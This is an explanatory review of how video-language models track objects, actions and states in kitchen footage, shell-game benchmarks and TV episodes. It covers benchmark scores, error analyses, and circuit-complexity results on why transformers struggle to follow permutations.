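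Systems built only to recognise actions also had trouble with this footage. The best one Perrett and colleagues tested named the verb correctly in 51% of cases, the object in 37% and both in 24%. Its developers had trained it on an earlier collection of similar kitchen videos, and it got both right 57.5% of the time on test footage from that collection, so accuracy in one set of kitchens does not guarantee accuracy in another.

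Counting makes any such weakness worse. If a model recognises each opening of a drawer with 90% reliability and its errors are independent, it recognises all of six openings only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right count for drawers, cupboards and other fixtures in 35.3% of cases. Llama 3.2, a language model that received no video, scored 31.0%. For the number of times an object moved, Gemini scored 13.0% with the video and Llama 35.5% without it. The average object in these videos moves only 2.4 times, so a habit of choosing small numbers may have helped Llama.

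To find out how much of the difficulty is visual, Perrett and colleagues replaced the video with the participants' written descriptions of their own actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 37.6% to 50.8% overall, from 39.6% to 63.6% on fine-grained actions, and from 20.8% to 38.5% on object movements. So recognising the actions was a large part of the problem. The model still got most questions about object movements wrong, but these errors were not necessarily failures of reasoning. The descriptions often omit exactly where an object went, and the questions identify objects by a box in an image that the model could no longer see.

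### What the gap in Minerva-Ego contains

Nagrani and colleagues did more than the other groups to trace where answers go wrong. They told their question writers to combine at least two skills in each question, such as counting, recognising state changes and putting events in order. In one question, the model has to say which object the person touched third after taking the oil and opening a drawer. The writers also produced a reasoning trace for each question, a numbered account of the evidence with times and objects. The traces average 122 words, 2.8 objects and 6.3 timestamps. A separate group then tried to answer the questions, and a third group reconciled any disagreements.

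The videos last from 10 seconds to 75 minutes and average 20 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40.1% of the questions right, GPT-5 37.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6%, GPT-4.1 30.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 30.5% and Qwen3-VL 29.3%. Twelve people who had not seen the videos before scored 91.8%.

The people had a large advantage. They watched the whole video at its full frame rate and could replay any part, while every model except Qwen3-VL received 64 evenly spaced frames. Actions in these kitchens last two seconds on average, and in a 20-minute video, 64 frames have about an 11% chance of catching a given action of that length. A typical answer depends on several such moments, so for many questions the frames probably did not contain enough evidence. Qwen3-VL received one frame per second and still came last, so missing frames cannot be the whole explanation.

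Nagrani and colleagues then varied the number of frames given to the two Gemini models. Flash answered without first writing a chain of thought.

| Frames | Seconds between frames in a 20-minute video | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (question and options only) | – | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | – | 23.0% | 29.3% |
| 64 | 18.75 | 31.7% | 40.1% |
| 256 | 4.7 | 37.7% | 44.5% |
| 512 | 2.3 | 40.1% | 49.1% |
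| 1,024 | 1.2 | 40.8% | 49.8% |

Going from 64 frames to 1,024 gave Pro another 9.7 points, less than a fifth of its original gap to people, and almost all of that gain came by 512 frames. The remaining 42-point gap can't be attributed to recognition alone, because 1,024 frames are still more than four seconds apart in the longest videos, people could replay what they had missed, and a model might recognise every event but lose track of the order. Still, a much larger frame budget was not enough for these two models to match people. Pro also scored 7.5 points above chance from the text alone, so some correct answers require no video.

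Thinking helped a little, raising Flash's score with 64 frames from 31.7% to 35.6%. The researchers could not turn thinking off in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, so they could make this comparison for only one model.

To see what kinds of mistakes the models made, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of four models against the human traces. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for correct perception of the relevant things, correct times, sound logic and completeness (no skipped steps). The models scored lowest on perception and well on logic and completeness. Grading with GPT-5 instead produced the same ranking of the models. The models' reasoning mentioned only 20–50% of the objects in the human traces.

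The grader received the human trace but not the video, so it might give no credit for a true observation that the human writer had left out. The instructions also defined sound logic as logic that follows from what the model believed it had seen, so an argument built on an imaginary event can get full marks for logic. A high logic score therefore does not mean that the model would reason well about the real events. Still, the pattern agrees with what Yu and colleagues found in synthetic clips.

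If models fail because they look in the wrong place or at the wrong time, showing them where and when to look should help. Nagrani and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 256 frames, using the human traces to identify the relevant objects. Circling those objects raised the score from 44.5% to 45.9%, writing their names on the frames raised it to 47.1%, and choosing frames in which they appeared, with no drawing, raised it to 47.4%. All three together gave 50.3%, a gain of 5.8 points, although the paper also reports the peak gain as 5.6.

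The gain was smaller without the human traces, when Gemini suggested which objects to look for and a separate detector found them. Object names and frame selection brought the score to 47.0%, but circles no longer helped. On EgoTempo, another set of egocentric questions, the same method raised the score from 39.9% to 42.1% with 32 frames.

Nagrani and colleagues take the gain from these hints as confirmation that current models fail mainly because they do not connect their reasoning to the right objects. The size of the gain supports that conclusion only modestly. Even with the best hints, the model got half the questions wrong, and increasing the number of frames from 256 to 1,024 helped almost as much. However, the hints were incomplete, covering only objects that someone moved and 82% of the objects mentioned in the traces. Selecting frames that contain a pot does not isolate the three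 seconds in which the cook lifts its lid, and circling the lid does not show what is happening to it. Much of the remaining error could therefore come from failing to recognise states and actions.

Models did relatively well on questions involving state changes and worse on counting and on questions about whether an event occurred. This may be because a lasting change appears in more frames than a brief event.

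### Wrong objects, wrong states and invented actions

Suppose a model wrongly reports that a cook lifted the lid of a pan. It may have confused the pan with another whose lid the cook did lift, which is an error about the object. It may have classified a closed lid as slightly open, which is an error about the state. Or it may have inferred the action because cooks usually check their food, without any evidence in the video. Examples from Minerva-Ego illustrate all three errors.

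In one video, a person rinses some eggs, and the question is which other object they touch first with their left hand. The correct answer is the smaller of two egg cartons, at 3:42. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed one of the two eggs, used a later part of the video and answered that it was the handle of a pan. The person did touch the handle, but not until 4:12, after the carton.

In one video, a person weighs ghee (clarified butter) on a digital scale. The scale reads 8, then 10 after the person adds more. When asked for the highest number on the display, the model answered 8. Unlike the models that called a closed cabinet open, it reported an old state, which had been correct a few seconds earlier.

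In one video, a person who is vacuuming picks up a mat just before 0:48. GPT-5 wrongly attributed the mat's movement to the vacuum cleaner pulling it. Its reasoning cited the mat's shift between frames, the vacuum head's closeness to the mat and the lack of any frame showing someone lifting it. The frames it cited were from 0:50 and 0:55, so it may never have received one that showed the person picking up the mat. Its answer replaced the real cause with something vacuum cleaners often do.

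The mat example shows why a missing frame and an invented action are hard to tell apart. GPT-5's inference was reasonable given its input, but it expressed confidence in an answer for which it had no direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more explicit about a similar gap. Asked to put three events in order, it wrote that the video did not clearly show the person drinking water, then chose an answer that placed the drinking last, when the person had actually drunk first.

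Seth and colleagues measured how often models invent things on a larger scale, by asking about plausible things that had not happened. One set of questions paired a real action, such as picking up an object, with a false one, such as throwing it. Another set replaced an object in the scene with an absent one that would fit the activity, such as carrots in a clip of someone cooking eggs. A third set took a false event for granted, so a question about where a person left their keys might become one about why they left their hat, in a video with no hat.

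| Kind of question | People | Best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this hand action occur? (yes/no) | 84.2% | 66.9% (MiniCPM) | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Did this object play a part? (yes/no) | 88.4% | 73.9% (GPT-4o) | 73.9% | 68.1% |
| How, why or where, sometimes about absent objects (open answer) | 80.1% | 57.3% (MiniCPM) | 53.2% | 51.4% |

A question with a false premise makes invention more likely, because a model that accepts the premise will supply a reason for the hat. These scores therefore overstate how often a model would invent an event without such a question, for instance when asked to describe the clip. They are more relevant to an assistant whose user misremembers what happened. People also found the questions difficult, and their answers agreed with one another only moderately.

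When Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM got a yes/no question wrong, they had usually said yes. The questions about hand actions had equal numbers of true and false versions, so a model that always said yes would score 50% while accepting every invented action. On images of furniture, the Qwen2.5-VL models more often made the opposite error, denying a connection that existed. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a model tends to make, but a cook who asks whether the garlic is already in the pot could leave it out after a false yes or add it twice after a false no.

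## Following identical objects: the shell game

In most kitchen footage, a model can lose sight of an object and find it again by its appearance. If the garlic went into a red pot, one frame showing the garlic going in and a later frame showing the pot are enough to locate it. The shell game removes this shortcut. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups, swaps the cups in pairs several times and asks where the ball is. The opening frames show which cup covers the ball, but the cups look the same in the last frame, so a model can only work out where the ball is by following the swaps.

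The game therefore tests whether a model can follow an object by its motion alone. Chance accuracy is 33% with three cups, and a tester can make the game harder by adding swaps without changing anything else in the scene.

### Shortcuts in real cup games

The Perception Test, a 2023 collection of real videos with questions, includes people playing this game. Gemini 3 Pro did well on the collection overall, so in March 2026 Liu and Lee checked whether the cup clips required any tracking. Of the 3,525 videos in the test portion, 189 showed a cup game. In some, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another. Two clips continued until the player lifted the cups and revealed the answer. In others, nobody moved the cups.

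After removing clips with such visual cues, Liu and Lee had 107 left, of which 65 showed exactly three cups and at least one swap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on what they call the full dataset, 36% on the 107 clips and 31% on the 65. The 80% probably covers all the subjects in the Perception Test, so the drop to 36% may partly reflect the different subject matter. But the two lower scores are about what guessing would give. Four other models scored between 34% and 42% on the 65 clips. With so few clips, guessing would usually score between about 22% and 45%.

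The real clips require a model to take the perspective of the person moving the cups as well as track the ball. Yang and colleagues point out that the answers count cups from that person's left. In 73 of the 107 videos the person faces the camera, so their left is the viewer's right. A model that followed the cup perfectly but counted from the viewer's left would get many of these wrong. It should still score around 47%, assuming that the ball ends up in the middle a third of the time, so confusing left and right can't fully explain scores as low as Gemini 3 Pro's.

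### VET-Bench

Liu and Lee then built a test without these complications. VET-Bench (Visual Entity Tracking Benchmark) has 50 cup games and 50 card games, all computer-generated. In the card games, the Queen of Hearts turns face down and changes places with two other cards. Each clip first shows the location of the ball or queen for two seconds, then five swaps of two seconds each. The model then chooses left, middle or right. No single frame reveals the target's position or which two objects are being swapped.

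Every off-the-shelf model tested performed near chance, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. These models included Gemini 3 Pro (34% on cups and 40% on cards), Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0.

Some of the written answers show what went wrong. Kimi K2.5 correctly reported that the ball started under the middle cup, but then said that the cups moved in various patterns and returned to their original positions, and concluded that the ball was still in the middle. Because the cups look identical and every clip ends with one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right, a model that compares only the first and last frames will always find the cups back where they started. Gemini 3 Pro listed individual swaps but often named the wrong pair of cups.

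A model with some ability to track the ball can still score near chance after five swaps. Suppose it updates the ball's position correctly at each swap with probability *p*, and otherwise picks one of the other two positions at random. After *n* swaps, it has the right position with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × ((3*p* − 1)/2)ⁿ. After five swaps, this is 63% if *p* = 0.9 but only 37% if *p* = 0.7, which is too close to the 33% expected from guessing to distinguish with 50 clips. Shorter games are therefore a better test of whether a model can track the ball at all.

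### One swap, and none

Liu and Lee varied the number of swaps. With no swaps, most models were almost perfect, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini got every clip right without writing any reasoning. This version tests only object permanence, because the ball stays where the opening frames showed it. Accuracy dropped sharply after a single two-second swap, so small errors adding up over a long game can't fully explain the failures. With more swaps, the models were soon guessing.

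Reducing the number of cups did not help either. With two, three and four cups, accuracy stayed close to the one half, one third and one quarter expected from guessing. The two-cup game is especially simple because every swap moves the ball to the other side. A model only needs to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd or even.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the exceptions in the clips without swaps. They often identified the correct cup at the start, then described swaps that never happened and gave the wrong answer. In one clip, a cup comes down over the ball on the right and nothing moves afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash listed seven swaps, one for each second from 0:02 to 0:08, and placed the ball in the middle.

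Both models were nearly perfect again when the question asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of the end, so the wording evidently affected what they reported seeing. A plausible explanation is that the models strongly associate three cups, a ball and a question about the end of the video with a shell game, and filled in the usual shuffle. A missing frame may explain GPT-5's mistake about the vacuum cleaner and the mat, but here every frame after the opening shows the cups standing still.

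### Swaps as still images

To follow cups in a video, a model must recognise which cups trade places and work out where the ball is after each swap. The *MET-Bench* test (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) makes the recognition easy. It gives the model the ball's starting position in words, then shows a sequence of still images, each marking which two of the three cups trade places. Another version also gives the swaps in words, such as "1 swap 3". A standard game has ten swaps.

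When models had to answer directly, they scored between 31% and 38%, whether the swaps were given in words or images. Telling them to think step by step produced a large difference between the word and image versions. This table gives the percent accuracy of four of the models when they wrote out their steps.

| Model | Identifying the swap in a single image | Ten swaps in words | Ten swaps in images | Images first translated into words |
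|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 98.2 | 36.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100 | 97.4 | 35.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 100 | 38.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 94.8 | 32.4 | 91.8 |

These models could read every image and could follow ten swaps described in words, but they failed when they had to do both at once. They regained nearly all the lost accuracy when they were asked to translate each image into words before giving the ball's position. Cohen and Mooney conclude that the main limit is reasoning over visual updates, not recognising them. Yu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their synthetic videos, where misidentified events caused most of the errors. The two results are compatible because Cohen and Mooney made their images as legible as possible. Their test reveals a problem that remains when recognition is easy, but recognition may fail first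 in ordinary video.

Models trained to reason at length did better on the images, but their scores varied widely. All eight that Cohen and Mooney tested scored 100% when the games were presented in words. With images, o4-mini was at chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 87%, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% or 100%. Extending the games to 20 images reduced every model in that experiment except Gemini 2.5 Pro to chance.

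Researchers have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on several versions of the game. It scored 100% on ten still images. Liu and Lee cite a score of 56% on VideoReasonBench, whose videos mark each swap with red arrows. On their own clips, which have no arrows, it scored near chance. The tests differ in other ways too, but the scores suggest that this model could keep track of a ball and had trouble recognising from motion alone which cups had swapped places.

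MET-Bench also has a less artificial part, based on the video game Minecraft. The model receives the player's current situation and next few actions, such as walking forward eight blocks, and picks the resulting situation from four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 88.4% of the time from written descriptions and 41.8% from screenshots, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this gap exists because the descriptions state positions and directions that a screenshot shows only indirectly.

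### Scores by November 2026

The strongest closed models improved quickly after the March tests. In October, Yang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the cup games and 96% of the card games in VET-Bench, and GPT-6.1 solved every game of both types. On the 107 real cup games, where hands cross in front of the cups and the viewpoint matters, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. GPT-6.1 used an average of 125 reasoning tokens per real game, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5.

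Both sets of clips were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so the model might have memorised the answers. To check, Yang and colleagues generated 56 new card games, and GPT-6.1 solved all of them. They also mirrored 103 of the real cup games left to right. The model scored 91.3% on the mirrored clips and 92.2% on the originals, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

Open models still lagged behind, with scores on VET-Bench ranging from 22% to 40% across eight model families, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Reasoning was not enough to fix this, as the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 24% on cups and 22% on cards. The open systems that solved most of the games had extra training or an external tracker. Liu and Lee, for example, trained Molmo2 to write out the object's path before answering.

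A month later, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* compared direct answers with answers given after thinking. It also added longer games, including cup videos with 16 swaps and still-image games with 50. Scores are percentages, and chance is 33% throughout.

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Still images, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
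| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 36.4 | 42 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 96 | 100 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking | 84 | 92 | 99 | 78 | 97 |

The effect of thinking is clearest in the GPT-6 Sol rows, because both use the same model. Without thinking, even this leading model of late 2026 scored at about chance level. The two Claude rows come from different versions, so the newer model could account for part of the difference. Thinking also uses extra tokens. On VET-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 984 tokens per video and GPT-6 Sol wrote 608.

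The two models' scores diverged in longer games. If Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes at a constant rate per swap, its accuracy would fall from 96% after five swaps to about 88% after sixteen, by the formula above. It scored 34%. The same calculation predicts 89% on 50 still images, where it scored 40%. The greater length must have made errors more frequent, perhaps because the model skipped swaps or lost its place among so many similar images. GPT-6 Sol did at least as well as a constant error rate would predict, scoring 78% on the long cup videos against a predicted 61%, and 97% on the 50 still images against a predicted 95%.

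By the end of 2026, some video-language models could solve the shell game. Models that answered directly without special training and most open models still could not, and at least one of the strongest thinking models failed on longer games.

### Following a person by name

Most things in real videos look different from one another, and people are even easier to tell apart, but these differences help only if the model connects the right appearance to the question. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* with questions about television series. Each question asks in what order a named character changes outfits during an episode and offers five possible answers. On 129 questions about the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.2%, InternVL2-8B 38.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 37.2% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B 23.3%.

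The researchers then replaced the character's name with another main character's and left the video and answer options unchanged. A model that followed the named person should usually change its answer, since the characters wear different clothes. The three open models did so in only 14–31% of cases, and in 4–17% for two other series, *Friends* and *Castle*. They were still using the video, because InternVL2's accuracy fell to 18.6% when black frames replaced the episode. The models apparently noticed the outfits but didn't work out who was wearing them.

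Gender was one of the easier cues. InternVL2 changed its answer in 11.9% of cases when the new name belonged to a character of the same gender, and in 40.0% when it belonged to a character of the other gender. The other two models showed the same pattern. All three treated same-gender characters, such as Sheldon and Howard, somewhat like identical objects.

In the name test, the new character's real sequence of outfits may not appear among the options, and nobody knows how often a perfect viewer would switch letters in that case. The models also favoured certain letters (InternVL2 chose E for 42% of questions), which lowers the rate of switching regardless of what the model saw. An open-ended version avoids both problems. When asked to describe the outfits in order, the three open models gave no fully correct answers in 151 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 in 52.

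Missing frames do not seem to be the main explanation. The open models received 16 frames per episode, more than a minute apart, but giving them one frame from each outfit did not raise their scores on *The Big Bang Theory*. On *Castle*, whose episodes are twice as long, the same change raised the scores of InternVL2 and Qwen2.5-VL by about 20 points. Doubling Qwen's frames from 16 to 32 improved its accuracy by 8.8 points but did not make it more sensitive to the name. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested small models from 2024 and early 2025, and ran only part of the protocol on Gemini, so their results do not show whether current models still make this mistake, though the name swap could easily check this.

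### Object identity in ordinary videos

*TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 2,323 questions about 1,951 real, everyday videos. The videos last 29 seconds on average and show indoor activities or scenes where objects often block one another. Software traced objects from frame to frame, and the researchers used the traces to derive questions about how often an object disappeared, whether it left the picture or went behind something, or which of two objects moved first. They discarded any question that a model could answer from the text alone, from a single frame or from frames in shuffled order. This removed 61% of the candidates, and people then checked a sample of the rest.

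People scored 89.3% and guessing would give 30.4%. GPT-5.5, the best of 23 models in May 2026, scored 47.1%.

| Kind of question | Chance level | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | 50.0% | 94.5% | 68.9% |
| Did the object disappear or reappear? | 50.0% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| How many times did it happen? | 25.0% | 84.0% | 18.3% |
| In what order did the events happen? | 10.4% | 80.0% | 24.8% |

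GPT-5.5 matched people at judging a single disappearance or return but did worse than chance at counting how many there were. On questions about objects or events that were not in the video, it got 42.8% right, compared with 89.5% for people.

The test is less informative about whether a returning object is the same one as before, although these questions are the closest match to the shell game. GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% on them. But five small open models that scored within about five points of chance overall got all of them right, and an older one got none right. This split would occur if almost all the questions had the same correct answer. There are also few such questions; Yang and colleagues counted 16 among the 1,845 they used.

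GPT-6.1 scored 52.5% on those 1,845 questions. It had solved every game in VET-Bench, but following three cups perfectly did not make it reliable at tracking what happened to objects in ordinary videos. Frame sampling may explain some of the gap. The researchers gave the model up to eight frames per second for the cup games but only 32 frames for each of these videos, or about one per second, so it could easily have missed a brief disappearance.

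### What cups leave out of a kitchen

The shell game isolates the difficulty of following one of several identical objects, which is fairly rare at home. A cook seldom has to follow one of three identical pots, because household objects usually look different from one another. These objects are hard to track because hands and doors hide them, people open and close them, and their contents change.

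The cups in VET-Bench change only their positions. Nobody lifts one partway through, moves the ball to another cup or adds a second ball. The target also keeps its appearance, whereas garlic goes into a pot whole or chopped and may come out as part of a sauce, so a question about it can require a model to recognise something that looks different. The cups move almost without pause for ten seconds, so a model does not have to search for the relevant part of the video, while the cook's three-second lift of the lid comes after seven minutes in which nothing happens to the pot.

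The real clips collected by Yu and colleagues come closer to these conditions. In one group, people stack cups with different animals drawn on them, and the model has to say which animal is at a given height in the tower. In another, people share out coloured papers and chopsticks among several cups, and the model has to say how many more of one kind would make the shares equal. For the food-preparation clips, it has to count the cuts, pours or ingredients, or give the order of the steps. Appearance helps to identify the objects in such clips, but the answer still depends on noticing each change and adding it to the earlier ones.

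## Combining a series of changes into a current state

A model can recognise every event in a clip and still report the wrong final state, because it also has to combine the events. How difficult that is depends on what each event does to the state.

### Overwriting, permuting and counting

Suppose a cook opens a pot, closes it, opens it again and closes it again. Each event *overwrites* the state. Closing the pot leaves it closed whatever its state was before, so a model that detects only the last event would still correctly report that the pot is closed.

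The swaps in a shell game *permute*, or rearrange, the cups. Suppose the ball starts under the left cup. If the player swaps the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups, the ball ends up on the right. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle. So the order matters, and a model can't determine whether a swap moved the ball without the result of the earlier swaps.

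Now suppose the cook opens a drawer, stirs the pot, opens the drawer again, washes a knife and opens the drawer a third time. To say how many times the drawer was opened, a model has to *count*. Missing one opening makes the answer wrong, but the order of the openings doesn't matter, so the model can tally them all at once.

A model has to follow swaps in order only when the objects look alike. As Liu and Lee point out, if the objects look different, the model can find the target by visual search, without step-by-step computation.

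### Errors on the simplest updates

Overwriting needs the least computation because the model has to find only the latest event that affected the state. An attention layer suits this search. The question about the lid supplies the query, tokens that show the lid moving supply matching keys, and a preference for later tokens picks out the last movement.

Even so, transformers can get the current state wrong. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of instructions modeled on the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. A "write" instruction stores a 0 or a 1. An "ignore" comes with a 0 or a 1 that has no effect. After a "read", the network has to produce the last stored value, so "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" calls for a 0. In the kitchen clip, the writes would be lid movements,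 the ignores would be chopping and stirring, and the read would be the question at the end.

The training strings were 512 symbols long, and about 80% of their instructions were ignores. The transformers appeared to master new strings of the same kind. But they made scattered errors when 98% of the instructions were ignores, which could put the last write far back, and also when only 10% were, which usually put it close. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory after every symbol, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training examples. The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in all and found many adjustments that reduced the errors, but none that reliably eliminated them. The most effective was to include the rare kinds of string in training, after which 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

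One likely cause is dilution. Attention converts match scores into weights that add up to one, and no weight is exactly zero. If the right token's score exceeds every other token's by *g*, its weight among *n* tokens is e^*g* / (e^*g* + *n* − 1). With *g* = 5, that is 60% among 100 tokens but only 13% among 1,000, and the remaining weight goes to tokens that should have no influence. Training the networks to concentrate their attention reduced the errors, but some then concentrated it on the wrong write. *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues) traces the failures to a similar pair of causes. Networks do not fully exclude irrelevant tokens, and they learn preferences for certain positions that can favour the wrong token at distances that training did not cover.

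These were small networks reading symbols, so the experiments don't show how often a large model misjudges whether a lid is on. Language models with around ten billion parameters could complete flip-flop tasks written in ordinary language, but they made rare errors, which became more common in longer sequences. The kitchen clip resembles the strings with few writes, since it has three lid movements among tens of thousands of visual tokens. But every frame of the closed pot shows the current state again, a safeguard the strings lack.

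The last event is not enough to determine the current state when it restores an earlier one. If the cook turns a burner up and then back to its previous setting, a model has to identify that setting. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) proposes a version of the task that includes such reversals.

### Counting and longer sequences

Counting also suits attention. If a layer weights all events equally, its output is an average, which shows what share of them were drawer openings. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) identify counting as the basic building block of the tasks that transformers can carry over to sequences longer than those they saw in training. They studied tasks that a finite-state machine can perform, such as following a lid or a fixed set of cups, and worked out which of them a program can solve by comparing counts.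 Such a program cannot solve the flip-flop task or track permutations of even two items.

The researchers then trained small transformers on 125 tasks, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. In the best run for each task, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on tasks inside the set, but on tasks outside it, accuracy dropped soon after strings passed 50 symbols. So overwriting may take little computation, but a transformer won't necessarily learn a method that works on longer sequences.

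Gemini 1.5 Pro's poor drawer counts in HD-EPIC are therefore unlikely to come from errors in addition. Missed or misread openings are a more plausible cause. Training can also raise scores on counting questions. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on training videos from the Perception Test raised its accuracy on 138 questions about counting actions from 38.4% to 71.7%. The gain may come more from better recognition of actions, or from learning which answers are common, than from better counting.

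### Why five identical objects are harder

Liu and Lee established with a theorem about circuits that permuting is harder in a precise sense. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, or the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

The theorem involves two classes of circuit, TC0 and NC1. In a TC0 circuit, the depth stays the same however long the input is, but each gate can take any number of inputs and check, for instance, whether more than half of them are 1. In an NC1 circuit, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers. In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC1 circuits can compute everything TC0 circuits can. Most researchers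 believe the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it.

In the theorem's version of the shell game, identical objects move around a grid of fixed size, slowly enough that a viewer can match each one from frame to frame. The task is to decide whether they finish in the order they started in. A system that could always find the final position of one chosen object could do this by finding each object in turn.

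Liu and Lee proved that this task is NC1-complete for any fixed number of objects, as long as there are at least five. This means an NC1 circuit can solve it, and a very simple circuit can translate any other NC1 task into it. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 circuits could solve every NC1 task, and the two classes would be the same.

An NC1 circuit can solve the task because it can combine the swaps in pairs instead of applying them one at a time. It combines swap 1 with swap 2, swap 3 with swap 4 and so on, then combines the results in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 swaps, ten rounds are enough.

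To show that the task is as hard as anything in NC1, Liu and Lee start from a result that David Barrington published in 1989. He had proved that it is NC1-complete to decide whether a long list of rearrangements restores the original order of five items. Swaps of neighbouring items are enough to make the problem this hard, and Liu and Lee turn any list of such swaps into a video:

- Five identical objects stand in a row, and any additional objects stand still elsewhere.
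- Each entry in the list becomes a short clip in which two neighbours trade places. One goes up, across and down while the other goes down, across and up, so they stay far enough apart for a viewer to tell which is which.
- The clips play one after another. The objects finish in their original order exactly when the swaps in the list cancel out.

A system that can answer the question about the video can therefore also solve the list problem.

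Earlier work showed that a TC0 circuit can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers directly. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can correctly track five identical objects through videos of every length, however well it is trained. A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model passes the result of each written step through its layers again. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) makes the same argument about language models, using the shell game and certain chess notations as examples.

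### What the theorem leaves unexplained

In March 2026, most models failed at games with three cups and five swaps, and many failed after a single swap. The theorem does not explain these failures, because it concerns five or more objects and videos of unlimited length.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) proves that a transformer can handle some finite-state tasks with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. This holds for any task that can be broken down into memory units, which store the most recent setting, and counters that wrap around like a clock. Tracking the order of up to four shuffled cups can be broken down this way, but tracking five cannot.

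Three cups take a little more arithmetic than the odd-or-even check that is enough for two. Number the positions 0 (left), 1 (middle) and 2 (right), and let the numbers wrap around, so that 3 is the same as 0. Swapping positions *a* and *b* then moves a ball from position *x* to position *a* + *b* − *x*. For example, swapping left and right gives 2 − *x*, which sends 0 to 2 and 2 to 0 and leaves 1 in place. If *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the sums *a* + *b* for five swaps, a ball that starts at *x*₀ ends at

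*c*₅ − *c*₄ + *c*₃ − *c*₂ + *c*₁ − *x*₀.

Suppose the positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, the ball starts on the left, and the swaps are left–middle, middle–right, left–right, left–middle and middle–right. Adding the two position numbers in each swap gives 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, so the ball ends at 3 − 1 + 2 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is the right-hand position. Following the ball one swap at a time gives the same answer, but a network can add all these numbers at once, so its depth does not have to grow with the number of swaps.

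A transformer can handle short games even with five cups. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed how to build one that combines *n* updates in 4 × log₂ *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. Five updates need 17 layers, and 64 updates need 29. Their figure of 32 layers for 107 updates omits the rounding.

They also trained transformers on sequences of permutations of five items, with the correct state labeled at every step. In the best runs, the depth a network needed grew by about 4.8 layers each time the sequence length doubled. According to a line fitted to these results, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. These networks were given clean symbols and trained on 100 million sequences, so a video model of the same depth would probably handle fewer. Still, a game of five swaps is far too short for the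 theorem to explain why models fail at it.

### Learning from final answers

A network may be able to represent a solution and still not find it in training. Training works through many small adjustments, each of which makes the network's answers slightly better. One obstacle in the shell game is that a partly correct method can be no better than guessing. Suppose there are five swaps, each equally likely to involve any of the three pairs of cups. If a model recognises four of them but has no information about the other one, the ball is still equally likely to be under each cup. If the only feedback is the final answer, learning to recognise one more swap therefore brings no improvement until the model can recognise and combine them all.

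Liu and Lee tested this kind of training on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used 500 cup videos that differed only in their swaps, gave the model eight frames per second, and supplied only the correct final answer. After 60 passes through the videos, the model still did no better than guessing. Liu and Lee compare this to training networks to tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of 1s, a task that a transformer can represent but rarely learns from final answers.

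This result comes from one small model and 500 videos, so it does not rule out that final answers can sometimes be enough. Cohen and Mooney used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 4B to answer directly. It scored 90.4% on their games with ten still images, which did not require working out the swaps from motion.

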